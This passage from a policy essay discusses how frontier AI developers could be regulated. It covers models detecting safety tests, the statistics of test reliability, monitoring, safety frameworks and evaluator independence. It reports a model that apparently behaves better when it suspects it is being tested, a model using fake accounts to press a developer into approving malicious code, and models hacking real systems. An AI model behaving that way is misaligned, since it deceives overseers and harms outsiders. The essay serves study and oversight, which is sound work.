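Unlike a fire door in a laboratory furnace, an AI model can often tell that it may be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a pre-release test in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

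A cautious regulator has to allow for the possibility that a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, even though it may behave exactly as it would have anyway. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving. If the tests resemble real use, its rate of misbehaviour is below 0.3% by the 3/n bound. But if the model suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does, only 40 of the results are informative, and the bound rises to 7.5%. The developer would then need 25,000 clean tests to get back to 0.3%, and no number would be enough if the model recognised every test.

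An equivalence test is even less reliable, because the two models it compares may differ in how well they recognise tests. Suppose an old model and a new one both misbehave 20% of the time when they don't recognise a test, and never when they do. The old model recognises 10% of tests and the new one 85%, so the old model will misbehave in 18% of tests and the new one in 3%. The new model looks six times as safe, but in real use, where neither mistakes its task for a test, they are equally dangerous.

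Anthropic and AISI already disagree about a case of this kind. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during an AISI test, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Both organisations found it the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were more aware of being tested. If a developer proposed the new training as a substitute for another safeguard, a regulator would have to settle that dispute before deciding whether the two were equivalent.

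Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The AI equivalent is to monitor models as they work, usually by having a second model read the first one's actions and written reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

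Regulators could put more weight on safeguards that do not depend on a model's good behaviour. For example, a reviewer can check whether a computer has an internet connection without assessing the model. Someone still has to do the check, as Anthropic found in 2026.

### How quickly failures come to light

In four incidents, Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. The company found three incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed only in August while collecting material for METR. The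 company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In one way, AI developers are much better placed than New Zealand's councils, which could not see inside the walls of leaking houses. A developer has a written record of nearly everything its models did in training and testing, and can search it once it knows what to look for. But a seven-month delay is long for a company that may release several models in that time, and in this case an outside reviewer's request led to the discovery. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic did not notice for eleven months a gap in the automated filters (classifiers) it uses against chemical and biological misuse.

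These incidents, like small gas leaks for offshore regulators, are useful because they reveal weaknesses before a disaster does. It is unclear how well they predict disasters. Anthropic's four incidents began with a wrongly configured test, and the number of such mistakes might fall as the company becomes more careful, even if its models become more dangerous.

### How frameworks spread without a regulator

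Safety frameworks spread among frontier developers without any approval, which shows how much copying alone can achieve. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025, 20 companies had promised to write one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 published by then. These share some elements, but fewer companies adopted those that could stop them from doing something profitable.

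| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 |
| Some kind of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
| Levels of ability that trigger new safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
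| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Developers also used the same name for frameworks that addressed different risks. Anthropic's covered weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and automated AI research, while Cohere's covered malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code.

The European rules, like the American ones, resembled what companies were already doing. In 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues compared the third draft of the European code of practice with what more than a dozen companies had published. For most of the draft's safety measures, they found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies, though they did not assess whether those companies would comply.

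Safety measures do not spread easily between AI companies, according to Ajeya Cotra of METR, who has talked with researchers at these companies. Sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is hard both socially and legally, and past attempts have run into difficulty. Researchers therefore learn about rivals' safety work mainly from published papers and reports, which seldom contain enough detail to copy it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies and outside investigators should publish much more evidence. The FDA similarly publishes the special controls for a new type of medical device, but its rules can name an accuracy test that everyone understands. Cotra thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are still too imprecise for anyone to verify.

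Later versions of the frameworks are stronger in some ways and weaker in others. In 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its list. In 2026 Anthropic began publishing long risk reports and let outsiders review them. But the third version of its framework dropped its promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance of safety. Nathan Calvin of Encode made this complaint among several others, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

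Dario Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility. He has long argued that Anthropic can start a "race to the top" by showing rivals that safe development is possible, and that this works far better if the company stays at the frontier. The spread of safety frameworks since 2023 is some evidence for this, but rivals can also copy the weaker promise.

Under plan approval, Anthropic would have had to ask the regulator before dropping its promise. The regulator would then have had to decide whether regular risk reports and outside reviews protect people as well as a commitment to stop, which is difficult because they work so differently. The regulator could at least have made Anthropic justify the change first. It could also have required the same commitment from every developer, so that keeping it would not have put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

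However, Anthropic might never have made such a promise in 2023 if it had needed permission to withdraw it. Its response to California's law suggests this. The company wrote a separate framework to comply with the law, which Calvin complains is weaker than the voluntary one and contains nothing binding on how Anthropic uses models internally. Also, hardly anyone could have approved a framework in September 2023, since Britain did not launch its AI institute until that November.

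### The same few experts

A regulator of frontier AI would have to recruit from a small group of people who know one another. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on California's law by Ziosi and 12 others, shows that six of its 18 authors and advisers had moved to new organisations by the time it came out in November 2026. One had gone to Anthropic and another to OpenAI, both of which the law regulates. A third had joined the California office that receives developers' reports of serious incidents. Two had joined Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research, and one had moved between research institutes.

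The report discloses these moves, and they are not evidence that anyone's advice was biased. But an official who reviews a developer's safety case may well have worked with the people who wrote it, and may hope to join them. Some people also appear in more than one role. Marie Buhl, for example, is the lead author of the paper that recommends safety cases and a co-author of AISI's December study of monitoring.

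METR has similar ties. According to its website, AI companies give it access to their models and the tokens to use them. It also partners with AISI and provides technical help to the European AI Office. If METR's methods missed a kind of risk, several apparently separate checks on developers might miss it too.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, states plainly that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such connections to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

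The ties have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic sharply and in public. But METR agreed with the company's overall view of the risk in all three of its 2026 reviews of the risk reports. That could be because METR is too close to the company, or because the risk really was low. METR's independence will be easier to judge when it thinks a developer's rating is wrong.

### Whether a few large firms are easier to supervise

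The best reason to expect this approach to work better for frontier AI than it did in some earlier fields is that there are so few developers. The American chemical security programme had authority for 242 full-time posts and had to judge plans from thousands of plants. The same number of people could give each of five frontier developers a permanent team of 48. Reviewers could then follow a model through training, instead of first learning about it from a finished safety case.

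METR has shown that a small organisation can do some of this. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single pilot with a one-month assessment window. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis.

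Such evaluators have less power than the supervisors inside banks to whom Amodei has compared them, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Gyges points out that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff. A law could fix both problems by giving reviewers a right of access and paying for more of them.

Close supervision of a few firms can still fail. The FAA had overseen Boeing, the only American maker of large airliners, for decades, but key engineers at the agency did not learn how much the 737 MAX's new software could do. Frontier developers also change their products much faster than Boeing. A regulator's permanent team inside each company would need to see new models and incident records as they appear, without waiting for the company to decide which documents to send.
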